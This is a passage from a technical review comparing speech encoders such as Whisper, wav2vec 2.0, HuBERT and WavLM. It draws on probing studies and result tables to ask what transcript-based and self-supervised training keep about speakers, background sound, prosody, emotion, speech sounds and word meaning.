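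The published word error rates of the "robust" wav2vec 2.0 model also give a rough idea of how much a language model helps. Radford and colleagues measured 19.8% on the Switchboard phone conversations and 9.2% on TED talks without a language model. Hsu and colleagues report 9.8% and 5.4% with language models built from matching text. Whisper large-v2 has 13.8% and 4.0%. The two groups standardised the transcripts differently, and Whisper had no language model made specifically for phone calls. Still, much of the gap between the two families on these sets could come from knowledge of likely English wording rather than how well the encoder handles unfamiliar sound. The OWSM-CTC result is consistent with this, because an encoder trained on many transcripts can learn likely wording itself.

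### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would be to train one encoder architecture four times, on audiobooks and on web audio, each with and without transcripts. All four versions would need the same number of hours of audio, probably tens of thousands, because Whisper's results were still poor with 3,400. The data exist. Ngo and colleagues published the identifiers of their web recordings and transcripts, and audiobooks are readings of known texts, which can serve as transcripts.

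After pretraining, the experimenter would have to remove any decoders and give all four encoders the same new output layer. Training that layer on LibriSpeech, as in the fine-tuning of Radford and colleagues' wav2vec 2.0 model, would give the encoders pretrained on audiobooks an advantage on similar speech, and the layer might learn patterns that fail on other speech. Labelled speech drawn equally from both pretraining sources would be fairer. The tests should use recordings from neither source, and should be run with and without a language model to distinguish better recognition of sounds from better prediction of words.

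If robustness comes from the recordings, both encoders trained on web audio should do well, with little difference between them. If it comes from the objective, the two trained on transcripts should do well, even the one that used only audiobooks. Existing results make the second outcome unlikely, since S2T Large and the LibriSpeech version of Whisper's architecture both did badly outside audiobooks. It is also possible that varied recordings help much more when each comes with its transcript. The evidence lacks results from a self-supervised encoder trained at this scale entirely on web audio. WavLM Large comes closest of the four model families, but it was trained mostly on audiobooks.

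## Speaker, emotion and background sound: what transcript training keeps and loses

Robustness tests measure how well a model transcribes, so they cannot show whether its encoder represents anything that a transcript leaves out. Hsu and colleagues' argument for learning from audio alone implies that Whisper's encoder loses information about the speaker's identity and mood. But Whisper's training doesn't penalise keeping this information, so the encoder's vectors need to be tested for it.

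### Identifying speakers from few examples

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Pre-trained Audio Encoders in the Low-Resource Condition*, compared wav2vec 2.0 Large, WavLM Large and three English-only versions of Whisper. They used tasks and heads from SUPERB, which a different group created. They froze the encoders and trained the heads on 1%, 5% or 10% of each task's labelled examples. For speaker identification they used VoxCeleb1, which contains YouTube clips of 1,251 celebrities, so 1% is about one recording per speaker and 10% is about eleven.

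The table shows the results for Whisper Medium, whose encoder is about as large as the other two. Each cell gives the scores with 1%, 5% and 10% of the labels. Intent classification means recognising what the speaker of a command wants, and slot filling means picking out the command's details, such as a place or a time.

| Task | wav2vec 2.0 Large | WavLM Large | Whisper Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
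| Speaker identification, accuracy (%) | 9.7 / 41.9 / 56.1 | 12.7 / 55.5 / 79.5 | 4.0 / 17.9 / 30.1 |
| Diarization, error (%, lower is better) | 10.2 / 9.2 / 8.2 | 6.4 / 5.2 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 4.6 / 4.4 |
| Keyword spotting, accuracy (%) | 85.2 / 94.3 / 95.9 | 93.6 / 95.9 / 96.8 | 96.7 / 98.0 / 98.0 |
| Intent classification, accuracy (%) | 12.5 / 53.1 / 77.9 | 26.0 / 91.3 / 94.4 | 73.7 / 98.2 / 98.8 |
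| Slot filling, F1 | 57.9 / 78.3 / 80.7 | 75.6 / 86.5 / 88.8 | 77.8 / 87.6 / 89.8 |
| Transcription, WER (%, lower is better) | 100.0 / 14.7 / 6.0 | 17.8 / 7.9 / 6.0 | 17.6 / 9.8 / 7.7 |
| Translation, BLEU | 0.2 / 0.2 / 7.2 | 0.7 / 4.2 / 7.0 | 1.0 / 4.2 / 6.5 |

At first sight, the results fit the prediction. With 10% of the labels, speaker identification accuracy is 79.5% using WavLM's vectors, 56.1% using wav2vec 2.0's and 30% using Whisper's. Whisper does best on tasks that depend on what someone said, especially when labels are scarce. Its tiny lead in transcription disappears with more labels, but this test uses LibriSpeech, and the other two models were pretrained on audiobooks from the same source. Translation scores are very low throughout. Yang and colleagues suggest that Whisper does worse at translation because SUPERB's procedure replaces its decoder with a new one.

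However, the comparison was uneven because the heads for wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM received a weighted sum of all layers, while Whisper's received only the last layer, which feeds its decoder. Yang and colleagues then repeated four of the tasks with a weighted sum for Whisper too. The table compares results on three of these tasks.

| Task and share of labels | Whisper Medium, last layer | Whisper Medium, weighted sum | wav2vec 2.0, weighted sum | WavLM, weighted sum |
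|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker identification, 1% | 4.0 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 12.7 |
| Speaker identification, 10% | 30.1 | 65.5 | 56.1 | 79.5 |
| Intent classification, 1% | 73.7 | 34.2 | 12.5 | 26.0 |
| Intent classification, 10% | 98.8 | 95.3 | 77.9 | 94.4 |
| WER, 1% | 17.6 | 24.6 | 100.0 | 17.8 |
| WER, 10% | 7.7 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

When the classifier gets the same kind of input from each model, Whisper identifies speakers better than wav2vec 2.0 and, with 1% of the labels, about as well as WavLM. Training on transcripts therefore does not in itself make an encoder discard information about the speaker. Whisper's advantage over wav2vec 2.0 may come from its training recordings, since VoxCeleb1 consists of web video and this version of wav2vec 2.0 was trained only on audiobooks. Using only the last layer had made Whisper look better on content tasks. With a weighted sum of layers and 1% of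 the labels, its lead over WavLM in intent classification shrinks from 48 points to 8, and it falls 7 points behind in transcription.

Fine-tuning Whisper Small's encoder was no more accurate for identifying speakers than using its frozen layers. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole encoder on 10% of the speaker labels and used its last layer to classify speakers, which gave 53.6% accuracy. A weighted sum of the frozen layers gave 55.0%, almost as good as wav2vec 2.0 Large, which has more than three times as many parameters.

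Whisper had the lowest diarization error even with the last layer alone, although diarization is a speaker task. Yang and colleagues explain this by saying that models also use the content of speech to work out who talks when. Diarization is also much easier than speaker identification, because the model has to tell apart only the few voices in one recording rather than pick one voice out of 1,251.

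### Where in the model the speaker fades

In *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a large drop between the middle and the end of the encoder occurs only in models trained on transcripts. They probed each layer of all four models for the identity of 20 Mandarin speakers.

| Model | Accuracy at the best layer (%) | Accuracy at the last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
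| WavLM | 99.8 (layer 1 of 12) | 94.8 |
| HuBERT | 99.5 (layer 5 of 12) | 95.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 99.3 (layer 1 of 12) | 95.0 |
| Whisper Base | 97.5 (layer 3 of 6) | 92.0 |

All four models lose four to six points of accuracy by the last layer. The test is easy because it has only twenty speakers, so the near-perfect scores could hide larger differences. With 98 speakers, WavLM's accuracy fell from about 97% in its first layers to 76% in its last four, but Zhou and colleagues report no such result for the other models. *Privacy-preserving Prosody Representation Learning* (2026) reports that HuBERT also scores below its published 81% on VoxCeleb1 when the head receives only the final layer. Comparing Whisper's last layer with a mixture of another model's layers therefore puts Whisper at a disadvantage.

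Speaker information in Whisper seems to be strongest in the middle layers. Zhou and colleagues found that it peaked at the third of six layers, and the layer weights learned by Yang and colleagues' heads for Whisper Medium were also largest in the middle. Stuhlmann and Saxer (*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Transformer Layers in Wav2Vec 2.0, XLS-R, and Whisper*, 2025) got the best speaker identification by keeping 16 of Whisper's layers, compared with 7 for wav2vec 2.0. However, their wav2vec 2.0 model appears to have been fine-tuned for transcription already, which could have removed speaker information from its later layers.

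The evidence conflicts on which layers of wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM hold the most speaker information. Zhou and colleagues found the most near the start, but Yang and colleagues' heads gave the largest weights to the last layers. Model size may explain the difference, since Yang and colleagues used Large models. In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2025), Chiu, Fung and colleagues probed 11 self-supervised models on 1,327 speakers. Accuracy generally fell towards the end, but in some Large and extra-large models it rose again in the deepest layers. This may be because the last layers are trained to predict targets that still depend partly on the voice, but Chiu and colleagues did not test this. Their layer-by-layer curves come from only 200 test clips, so each clip changes accuracy by half a percentage point.

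Whisper loses far more speaker information between the encoder and the decoder. Chemudupati and colleagues froze the English-only Whisper Base and trained a classifier on a weighted sum of its decoder layers. With all of VoxCeleb1's training labels, the classifier identified the speaker 7.6% of the time. Yang and colleagues had reached 41.2% with the same model's encoder and a tenth of the labels. Chemudupati and colleagues conclude that Whisper's representations are not universal, but their evidence concerns the decoder, which produces the text. The claim that transcript training discards speaker information is largely correct for the decoder.

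Fine-tuning the whole model raised accuracy to 84.9%. This is close to WavLM Base's 84.5%, but WavLM's encoder was frozen, while Whisper was fine-tuned on about 145,000 labelled recordings. The result shows that Whisper can learn to recognise speakers, but it doesn't show that Whisper could do so before fine-tuning.

Deep encoder layers still carry information about broader features of the voice. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on each of the 32 encoder layers of Whisper large-v3. The best probe for a speaker's gender, at layer 25, was 94.6% accurate.

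### What gives WavLM its lead on speakers

WavLM differs from HuBERT in its training procedure and, in the Base+ and Large versions, in its recordings. The published scores that Chemudupati and colleagues list for speaker identification help to separate the two:

- HuBERT Base, trained on 960 hours of audiobooks: 81.4%
- WavLM Base, trained on the same audio: 84.5%
- WavLM Base+, trained on 94,000 hours from several sources: 89.4%

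The first gain, of 3.1 points, cannot come from the recordings. It probably doesn't come from mixing in a second voice either, because Chen and colleagues found almost the same score without the mixing. The second gain is larger, at 4.9 points, but we can't attribute all of it to more varied audio, because Base+ also had longer training and different labels.

WavLM's lead in diarization depends on the test. WavLM beat HuBERT on SUPERB, which uses artificial mixtures. *On the Use of Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Speaker Diarization and Separation* (Baroudi, Bredin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on DIHARD 3, a collection of real recordings from many settings, by putting each frozen encoder into a modern diarization system.

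| Encoder | Pretraining audio | Diarization error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned filters, no pretrained encoder | none | 22.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 960 hours of audiobooks | 20.4 |
| HuBERT Base | 960 hours of audiobooks | 20.3 |
| WavLM Base | 960 hours of audiobooks | 20.9 |
| Conversational WavLM | 663 hours of conversation | 17.3 |
| w2v-BERT 2.0 | 4.5 million hours in over 143 languages | 16.4 |

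WavLM Base did better than the other two audiobook models on the training and development recordings, but slightly worse on the test set. Conversational WavLM, trained with WavLM's method on fewer hours of recorded conversations, reduced the error by about a sixth. This supports the view that the recordings matter more than the objective. But the conversational collection includes recordings from DIHARD 3 itself, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the test material. The larger w2v-BERT, which combines the objectives of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, differs from the other models in too many ways to isolate a cause.

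WavLM also did best when Baroudi and colleagues tested the separation of two overlapping voices. SepFormer, the strongest of three separation networks, achieved 20.4 decibels of improvement on its own and 20.9 with vectors from WavLM added. Vectors from wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT made the result very slightly worse (20.2 and 20.3). The test again used artificial mixtures, which resemble WavLM's training input. It seems that mixing voices during pretraining helps mainly with speech of that kind, and that handling real conversation requires training on recordings of it.

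### Background sound

Whisper's encoder retains information about background sound, whereas engineers often try to make a speech recogniser robust by training it to produce the same vectors with and without noise. In *Whisper-AT*, Gong and colleagues ran clips from ESC-50, a set of 2,000 environmental sounds in 50 classes, through a frozen Whisper Large encoder. They then trained a linear classifier on each layer's output to identify the sound. Accuracy fell in the deeper layers of the other speech recognisers they tested, including ones based on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, but even Whisper's last layer still represented the sounds well.

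| Frozen encoder and input to the classifier | ESC-50, accuracy (%) | AudioSet, average precision |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, "robust" version, weighted sum | 78.5 | 18.1 |
| HuBERT X-Large, weighted sum | 82.2 | 18.5 |
| Whisper Large, last layer | 87.0 | 20.6 |
| Whisper Large, weighted sum | 90.2 | 25.7 |

AudioSet is a collection of YouTube clips with 527 sound labels. On both sets, Whisper's last layer alone beats a mixture of all the layers of the other two models, so training on transcripts did not remove information about sounds that transcripts almost never mention.

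Gong and colleagues conclude that Whisper first identifies the background sound and then uses that information to transcribe the speech. Across the 50 classes of sound they compared, the better a classifier could recognise a sound from Whisper's last layer, the less that sound tended to interfere with transcription when mixed loudly with speech. Whisper was rarely robust to sounds that the classifier couldn't recognise, but some recognisable sounds still caused many errors, perhaps because they cover the speech. This correlation doesn't prove that Whisper uses the information. They also ran the classifier on clips without speech, and Whisper may represent a siren differently when someone is talking over it.

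The most likely reason for the gap between the models is the recordings they were trained on. Neither of the other two models had many environmental sounds in its pretraining data. Size does not explain the gap, since Whisper Base recognises background sounds better than HuBERT X-Large, which has more than ten times as many parameters.

Chemudupati and colleagues tested whether Whisper's robustness carries over to other tasks. They trained heads on clean speech, then added background noise, room echo or both to the test recordings. They left out speaker identification because frozen Whisper did so poorly on it even without them. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy with noise alone, followed by the accuracy with both noise and echo.

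| Frozen model | Keyword spotting (%) | Intent classification (%) | Emotion recognition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 86.5 / 56.3 | 69.3 / 50.9 | 51.5 / 27.0 |
| HuBERT Base | 84.6 / 51.6 | 78.7 / 59.1 | 53.5 / 29.1 |
| Robust HuBERT | 92.2 / 66.5 | 91.4 / 71.1 | 57.2 / 33.4 |
| WavLM Base+ | 90.1 / 72.4 | 83.1 / 68.2 | 55.1 / 27.1 |
| Whisper Base | 97.0 / 88.2 | 88.7 / 80.9 | 64.2 / 38.2 |

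Whisper does best in every column except intent classification with noise alone, where Robust HuBERT is ahead. Robust HuBERT was trained so that a classifier could not tell from its vectors whether the input was noisy. Removing information about noise can therefore also make a model robust, and Gong and colleagues recommend it for models with little training data. All the models handle echo poorly. With both noise and echo, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM recognise emotion hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing among four labels.

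### Prosody

Prosody covers pitch, loudness, rhythm and pauses. In *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know*, Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke (2026) studied how prosody marks the end of a speaker's turn in conversation. They trained a detector on an encoder's vectors alone, then again with 41 separately computed prosodic features added. If the added features improve detection, the vectors lacked some useful prosodic information.

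The measure of success was the probability that the detector scores a moment at the end of a turn above a moment elsewhere. On a public collection of conversations, a detector using a plain spectrogram reached 0.763, and adding prosodic features raised this by 0.085. Of that gain, 0.059 came from the timing of the turn and the rest from differences between speakers. With vectors from wav2vec 2.0 Base or Whisper Small, the detector scored between 0.897 and 0.995, and the timing information in the prosodic features added at most 0.002. For this purpose, then, Whisper, which is trained on transcripts, encodes as much prosody as wav2vec 2.0, which is trained on audio alone. However, both encoders process a whole clip at once, so a frame's vector may already reflect the silence that follows it, which would make the end of a turn easier to find.

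Sharon and colleagues looked more closely at their own speech recogniser, also trained to output text. They tried to reconstruct each prosodic feature from its vectors, where a score of 1 meant perfect reconstruction and 0 meant doing no better than predicting the feature's average. The median score rose from 0.33 for the spectrogram to 0.53 after the first block of layers, then fell to 0.48 in the middle and 0.20 at the end. This encoder makes prosody easier to recover at first and then loses much of the detail, similar to what Whisper does with speaker information. They did not try the reconstruction on Whisper or wav2vec 2.0.

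Self-supervised training may add little to the prosodic information in wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, probed the Base versions of both at successive points in pretraining. They could decode pitch and word stress from the earliest checkpoints, with little difference between layers. The models seem to carry these properties over from the input audio without needing to learn them.

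Chiu and colleagues' study also includes five networks trained only to tell speakers apart. These recognised speakers almost perfectly, but whether speech was slow, normal or fast could be identified from their vectors only 68% to 72% of the time, against 85% to 90% for the self-supervised models. Training a model on a narrow target, whether the words or the speaker, can evidently make it lose other information. But this comparison, too, is between different parts of the models: the final output of the speaker networks and the best layer of the self-supervised ones.

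### Emotion and signs of illness

Researchers disagree about how well Whisper represents emotion. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) argues that training on text biases Whisper towards the literal meaning of words, so it would misjudge a friendly sentence spoken in a bitter tone. It also criticises self-supervised encoders for mixing emotional tone with speech sounds. *Prompt Amplification and Zero-Shot Late Fusion in Audio-Language Models* (2026) says that Whisper models did worse on emotion than WavLM and HuBERT models of similar size.

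Chemudupati and colleagues found no such deficit on IEMOCAP, a set of acted dialogues with four emotion labels. The decoder states of frozen Whisper Base gave 65.0%, against 63.4% for wav2vec 2.0 Base, 64.9% for HuBERT Base and 65.9% for WavLM Base. Whisper's decoder states had lost nearly all trace of the speaker, but a classifier can guess some emotions in IEMOCAP from the words, because people in different moods also say different things.

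The benchmark by Bhalla and colleagues includes a better test of tone. In the RAVDESS recordings, actors speak the same two sentences in every emotion, so a model can't identify the emotion from the words. The next table shows results for RAVDESS, IEMOCAP and six medical conditions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Task | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | WavLM | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
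| Emotion, RAVDESS | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Emotion, IEMOCAP | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Depression | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Aphasia (language loss after brain injury) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Dysarthria (weak control of the speech muscles) | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
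| Voice disorders | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Whisper's score of 0.87 on RAVDESS shows that its encoder represents tone of voice as well as words. It doesn't show that Whisper represents tone better than the self-supervised models do, because those models appear to have been fine-tuned for transcription, which may have weakened any information about emotion in their last layers.

Among the medical conditions, Whisper does best on Alzheimer's disease, which affects people's choice of words, and on dysarthria, which affects articulation, so its lead is not limited to conditions that change word choice. WavLM does best on voice disorders, which affect the sound. No encoder detects depression reliably. Most of the samples are small. The Alzheimer's test has 46 people, and the confidence interval for Whisper's score runs from 0.59 to 0.89. HuBERT and WavLM, which share an objective, differ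 by 0.19 on voice disorders and 0.21 on Parkinson's disease, more than WavLM and Whisper differ on any task here.

Whisper's sensitivity to background sound could also distort medical results. Bhalla and colleagues warn that classifiers may detect differences in recording conditions instead of illness. If patients were recorded in a clinic and healthy people at home, an encoder that represents the room would make it easier for a classifier to separate the two groups by location.

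Other studies suggest that emotion is hard to read from both kinds of model. Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Speech Foundation Models Not Learn About Speech?*, trained classifiers on every layer of Whisper, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and others for ten tasks. Emotion and word stress were difficult for most of the models, while detecting whether a recording had more than one speaker was easy. In Chiu and colleagues' study, self-supervised models scored about 90% or more on emotion, but 84% of the collection is ordinary speech labelled "neutral", so always answering "neutral" would score almost as well.

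Whisper's representation can also be improved in this respect without making transcription less accurate. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) presents WhisperPro, a version of large-v3 with added vectors for prosody. Small probes predicted emotion, speaker, pitch and loudness much more accurately from these vectors than from Whisper's original representations, and the WER fell slightly.

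### How the choice of probe changes the ranking

Many of these comparisons rest on gaps of a few points, which a different head can reverse. *Speech Self-Supervised Representation Benchmarking* (Zaiem, Kemiche et al., 2023) tested nine frozen self-supervised encoders with two heads for each task. For emotion, one was SUPERB's linear head, which averages the vectors over the whole recording and has about 3,000 weights for a Base model. The other was ECAPA-TDNN, a speaker-recognition network with 7.3 million weights that can capture changes over time. The table shows accuracy on IEMOCAP for six of the encoders, with their rank among all nine.

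| Encoder | Linear head | ECAPA-TDNN head |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM Large | 75.3 (1st) | 77.4 (2nd) |
| HuBERT Large | 71.3 (2nd) | 71.5 (7th) |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 69.3 (3rd) | 68.4 (9th) |
| HuBERT Base | 67.5 (4th) | 78.2 (1st) |
| WavLM Base+ | 67.1 (5th) | 72.6 (4th) |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 66.4 (6th) | 73.2 (3rd) |

With the linear head, every Large model in the table beats every Base model. With the bigger head, HuBERT Base comes first and wav2vec 2.0 Large last. The rank correlation between the two orders is only 0.34, where 1 would mean identical orders. It is 0.66 for intent classification and 0.75 for deciding whether two recordings have the same speaker. Transcribing LibriSpeech, the test developers use most, is least affected by the choice of head, with a correlation of 0.97.

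The two WavLM models made the fewest errors in comparing speakers with either head, so their advantage on that task is fairly secure. The rest of the ranking is less secure. With the simpler head, DistilHuBERT, a compressed version of HuBERT, had an error rate of 9.1%, compared with 5.3% for wav2vec 2.0 Base. With ECAPA-TDNN, both had error rates of about 2.8%.

Zaiem and colleagues argue in a longer version of the study, *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (2023), that benchmarks should use larger heads. Larger heads gave better results and generalised better, and small ones may push developers towards needlessly big encoders. Larger heads make sense for choosing an encoder for a product, but they make it harder to tell what an encoder represents, because a head with millions of weights can learn much of the task itself.

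*Whisper-AT* shows that the choice of head also affects comparisons with Whisper, which neither version of the study includes. On AudioSet, Whisper Large led HuBERT X-Large by 7.2 points with a simple head on a weighted sum of layers. With a Transformer head that could combine the layers differently for each sound, HuBERT gained 1.7 points and Whisper gained 7.3, widening the gap to 12.8 points.

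## Sounds, words, grammar and meaning: what is learned without text

Transcripts leave out the speaker's voice and mood, but they contain linguistic information that a recording does not mark. Spaces show word boundaries. A word is spelled the same whoever says it, and "bear" and "bare" are spelled differently although they sound alike. If predicting text gives an encoder linguistic knowledge that audio alone cannot, Whisper's encoder should represent words, grammar and meaning better than wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM do.

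There are reasons to doubt this. The masked stretches in self-supervised training last about as long as a short word, so learning which words tend to occur together helps a model predict what is hidden. Whisper's decoder receives the earlier text and can learn spelling and word order itself, which leaves less for the encoder to learn.

### Where sounds and words appear in the layers

Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative Layer-wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, measured how closely each layer of eleven models matches speech sounds and words. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which compares two sets of vectors that describe the same items. One set, $X$, contains a layer's vectors for about 7,000 short segments of LibriSpeech. The other, $Y$, contains the label of each segment, written as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place reserved for, say, the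 vowel in "bet". CCA finds the weighted sum of the numbers in $X$ and the weighted sum of the numbers in $Y$ that correlate most strongly:

$$(v_1, w_1) = \arg\max_{v,\,w} \; \mathrm{corr}(v^\top X,\; w^\top Y)$$

CCA then finds further pairs of weighted sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The final score is a weighted average of all the correlations and has a maximum of 1. CCA has an exact solution, so its score, unlike a probe's, does not depend on the design of a classifier.

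In wav2vec 2.0, the first and last Transformer layers correlate strongly with the output of the convolutional layers, which represents the sound of individual frames, while the middle layers correlate with it much less. Correlation with speech sounds and words peaks in the middle layers and falls in the highest ones. In HuBERT and WavLM, information about sounds and words is concentrated in higher layers. A network with random weights showed hardly any change from layer to layer, so these patterns come from training, not the architecture.

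*What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* used CCA to compare the models' representations with words' pronunciation, parts of speech and broad categories of meaning, such as "group" or "act". For wav2vec 2.0, the correlation with all three peaked at layers 5 to 7 of 12 in the Base model and 8 to 11 of 24 in the Large model. For HuBERT and WavLM, it peaked in much higher layers. The study also used recordings of conversation to test directly how well the models could tell whether two clips contain the same word and find word boundaries to within 20 milliseconds.

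| Model | Best layer for matching words | Average precision | Best layer for boundaries | Boundary F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 8 | 0.93 | 7 | 34.3 |
| HuBERT Base | 9 | 0.94 | 9 | 39.2 |
| WavLM Base | 10 | 0.95 | 8 | 37.6 |

A small recurrent network trained on the vectors came close to a perfect score of 1 at matching words, while an earlier system that used a spectrogram had reached 0.84. Word boundaries were much harder to find. A method that involved no training and placed a boundary wherever neighbouring frames differed sharply had an F1 score below 40%, which means that the vectors do not clearly mark where words begin and end. The middle of a word still identifies it well, as a single frame from the centre correlated with the word's identity as strongly as the average of all its frames.

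### Why the last layers differ

Pasad and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to their prediction targets. Each wav2vec 2.0 target covers only 25 milliseconds of sound, so the model's last layers have to return to that level of detail. The targets of HuBERT and WavLM come from a middle Transformer layer and already resemble speech sounds. In first-round HuBERT models, whose targets are clusters of MFCCs, phonetic information peaks at a lower layer than in models from later rounds. This suggests that the source of the targets matters more than the form of the loss, and Huo and Dunbar later found the same by changing only the loss.

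An earlier study seems to show a larger effect of the objective. In *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chung, Belinkov and Glass (2020) trained nine small models on LibriSpeech with three objectives, none of which involved predicting text: contrastive predictive coding, predicting the next frames of a spectrogram, and filling in masked parts of one. Models with the same objective always had more similar representations than models with different objectives, even when the architecture changed from a recurrent network to a Transformer. In contrastive predictive coding, the choice of distractors also affected similarity more than the type of network did. Because all nine models were trained on the same recordings, these results are better evidence for the effect of the objective than a comparison of released models. They do not contradict Huo and Dunbar, since the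 objectives differed in their targets as well as their loss.

More recent measurements found an abrupt change at the end of wav2vec 2.0. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026), in *INSIDESSL*, calculated three properties of each layer without using any labels. One is the entropy of the vectors for a recording, which measures how many directions they spread over:

$$E = -\sum_r \tilde{\lambda}_r \log \tilde{\lambda}_r$$

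Here $\tilde{\lambda}_r$ is the share of the vectors' total size that lies along direction $r$. The entropy is 0 if all the vectors lie along one line and reaches its maximum, which the study scales to 1, if they spread equally over every available direction. In most of the models, the entropy was about 0.82 at the start and 0.75 at the end. In wav2vec 2.0 Base, it dropped sharply around layer 11, almost to the level of a plain spectrogram.

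The other two properties are how sharply the vectors change direction from frame to frame, and how stable they are when the recording has added noise, a shifted pitch or short gaps. wav2vec 2.0 Base also became much more sensitive to these distortions near its output, while HuBERT and WavLM remained stable. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda suggest the quantiser as a possible cause but do not rule out others. The quantiser cannot fully explain the sensitivity, because data2vec, which predicts continuous vectors and has no quantiser, showed the same increase near its output. The last layer of wav2vec 2.0 is therefore a poor guide to what the model has learned, and comparing it with Whisper's last layer would overstate the benefit of training on text.

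### Adding and subtracting speech sounds

The self-supervised models also arrange speech sounds in a way that phoneticians would recognise. The consonants [b] and [d] are voiced, meaning that the vocal folds vibrate, while [p] and [t] are their voiceless counterparts. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested whether the difference between [d] and [t] is a reusable "voicing" direction. If it is, adding it to the vector for [p] should give roughly the vector for [b]:

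$$r_{[b]} \approx r_{[p]} + (r_{[d]} - r_{[t]})$$

The study identified 236 sets of four English sounds that should be related in this way, covering features such as voicing, nasality and lip rounding. It also identified 468 sets from a collection of 95 other languages. It counted a set as a success if the calculated vector was closer to the expected sound than a random other sound was, though still less close than another recording of that sound.

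| Representation | English (%) | 95 other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram | 0 | 0 |
| MFCCs | 19 | 19 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 61 | 39 |
| HuBERT Large | 94 | 45 |
| WavLM Large | 92 | 93 |

On English, HuBERT and WavLM reached these scores in their last layer and wav2vec 2.0 in a middle one, which matches the layer profiles from CCA. The models had learned this structure from unlabeled English recordings, yet WavLM did just as well on the other languages, where 68% of the sets included a sound that English lacks, while HuBERT's score halved. The two models share a training objective, but WavLM was trained on more varied audio, which may explain the difference. Its training with mixed and noisy input could also have helped, and the study does not separate these two explanations.

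WavLM also represents degrees of voicing and nasality, not only their presence or absence. Choi and colleagues trained a vocoder, a network that turns vectors back into sound, on the model's last layer. As they varied how much of a direction they added to a speech sound's vectors, the corresponding acoustic property of the resynthesised speech rose or fell steadily. Transcripts don't record these degrees, so they would be difficult to learn from text alone. But the main comparison does not include Whisper, whose encoder could contain the same directions because it also has to distinguish [b] from [p].

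### Restoring a missing sound

Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 have been compared on a test that psychologists devised for people. When a cough or a burst of noise replaces a sound in a word, listeners often hear the word as complete. Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2025), in *Under the Hood*, gave both models 30 long English words, such as "taxonomy", and 30 invented words, such as "nastonomy", each with one consonant covered or removed. They used probes to test whether the encoder's vectors at that point still indicated how a speaker would have produced the missing sound: where in the mouth, in what manner, and with or without voicing.

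When noise or silence replaced the consonant, the probes recovered all three properties better from wav2vec 2.0 than from Whisper large-v3. The probes on wav2vec 2.0 also recovered place and manner better in real words than in invented ones, while those on Whisper showed no difference. wav2vec 2.0's encoder seems to use knowledge of English words to fill the gap. This resembles its pretraining task, in which it identifies masked stretches of speech from their surroundings. Gessinger and colleagues suggest that Whisper may treat real and invented words alike because its text tokens are often parts of words that also occur in invented words.

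The result does not show what a model can learn from audio alone, because this version of wav2vec 2.0 had also been fine-tuned on 960 hours of transcribed speech. Averaging over layers also puts Whisper at a disadvantage, because its encoder comes close to wav2vec 2.0 only in the late layers. In the early layers, the odds of a correct answer about manner (the number of right answers for each wrong one) were about nine times as high for wav2vec 2.0 as for Whisper. In the late layers they were only 1.4 times as high.

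Neither model behaves like human listeners, who restore a missing sound when noise fills the gap but not when the gap is silent. Both models did worst with noise, often representing the missing consonant as a hissing sound like [s] or [f], as if the noise were speech.

### Words that sound alike and words that mean the same

A model can recognise words reliably without representing what they mean. In *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of similar-sounding words, such as "dog" and "dig", with pairs of words with similar meanings, such as "dog" and "puppy". They cut the words out of LibriSpeech recordings, ran each one through wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and a multilingual model, and measured the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors. In every layer of every model, similar-sounding words were closer together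 than synonyms. Synonyms were only slightly closer than random pairs.

This shows which differences are largest in the vectors, not everything they contain. Choi and colleagues point out that a trained classifier could still extract information that has little effect on distances. The test is also hard because a word cut out of its sentence lacks the context these models use to predict hidden speech. When the same comparison used an English word and its translation into another language, even the English-only WavLM placed them closer together than random pairs. Some of that closeness could again come from sound, since related languages share many similar-sounding words.

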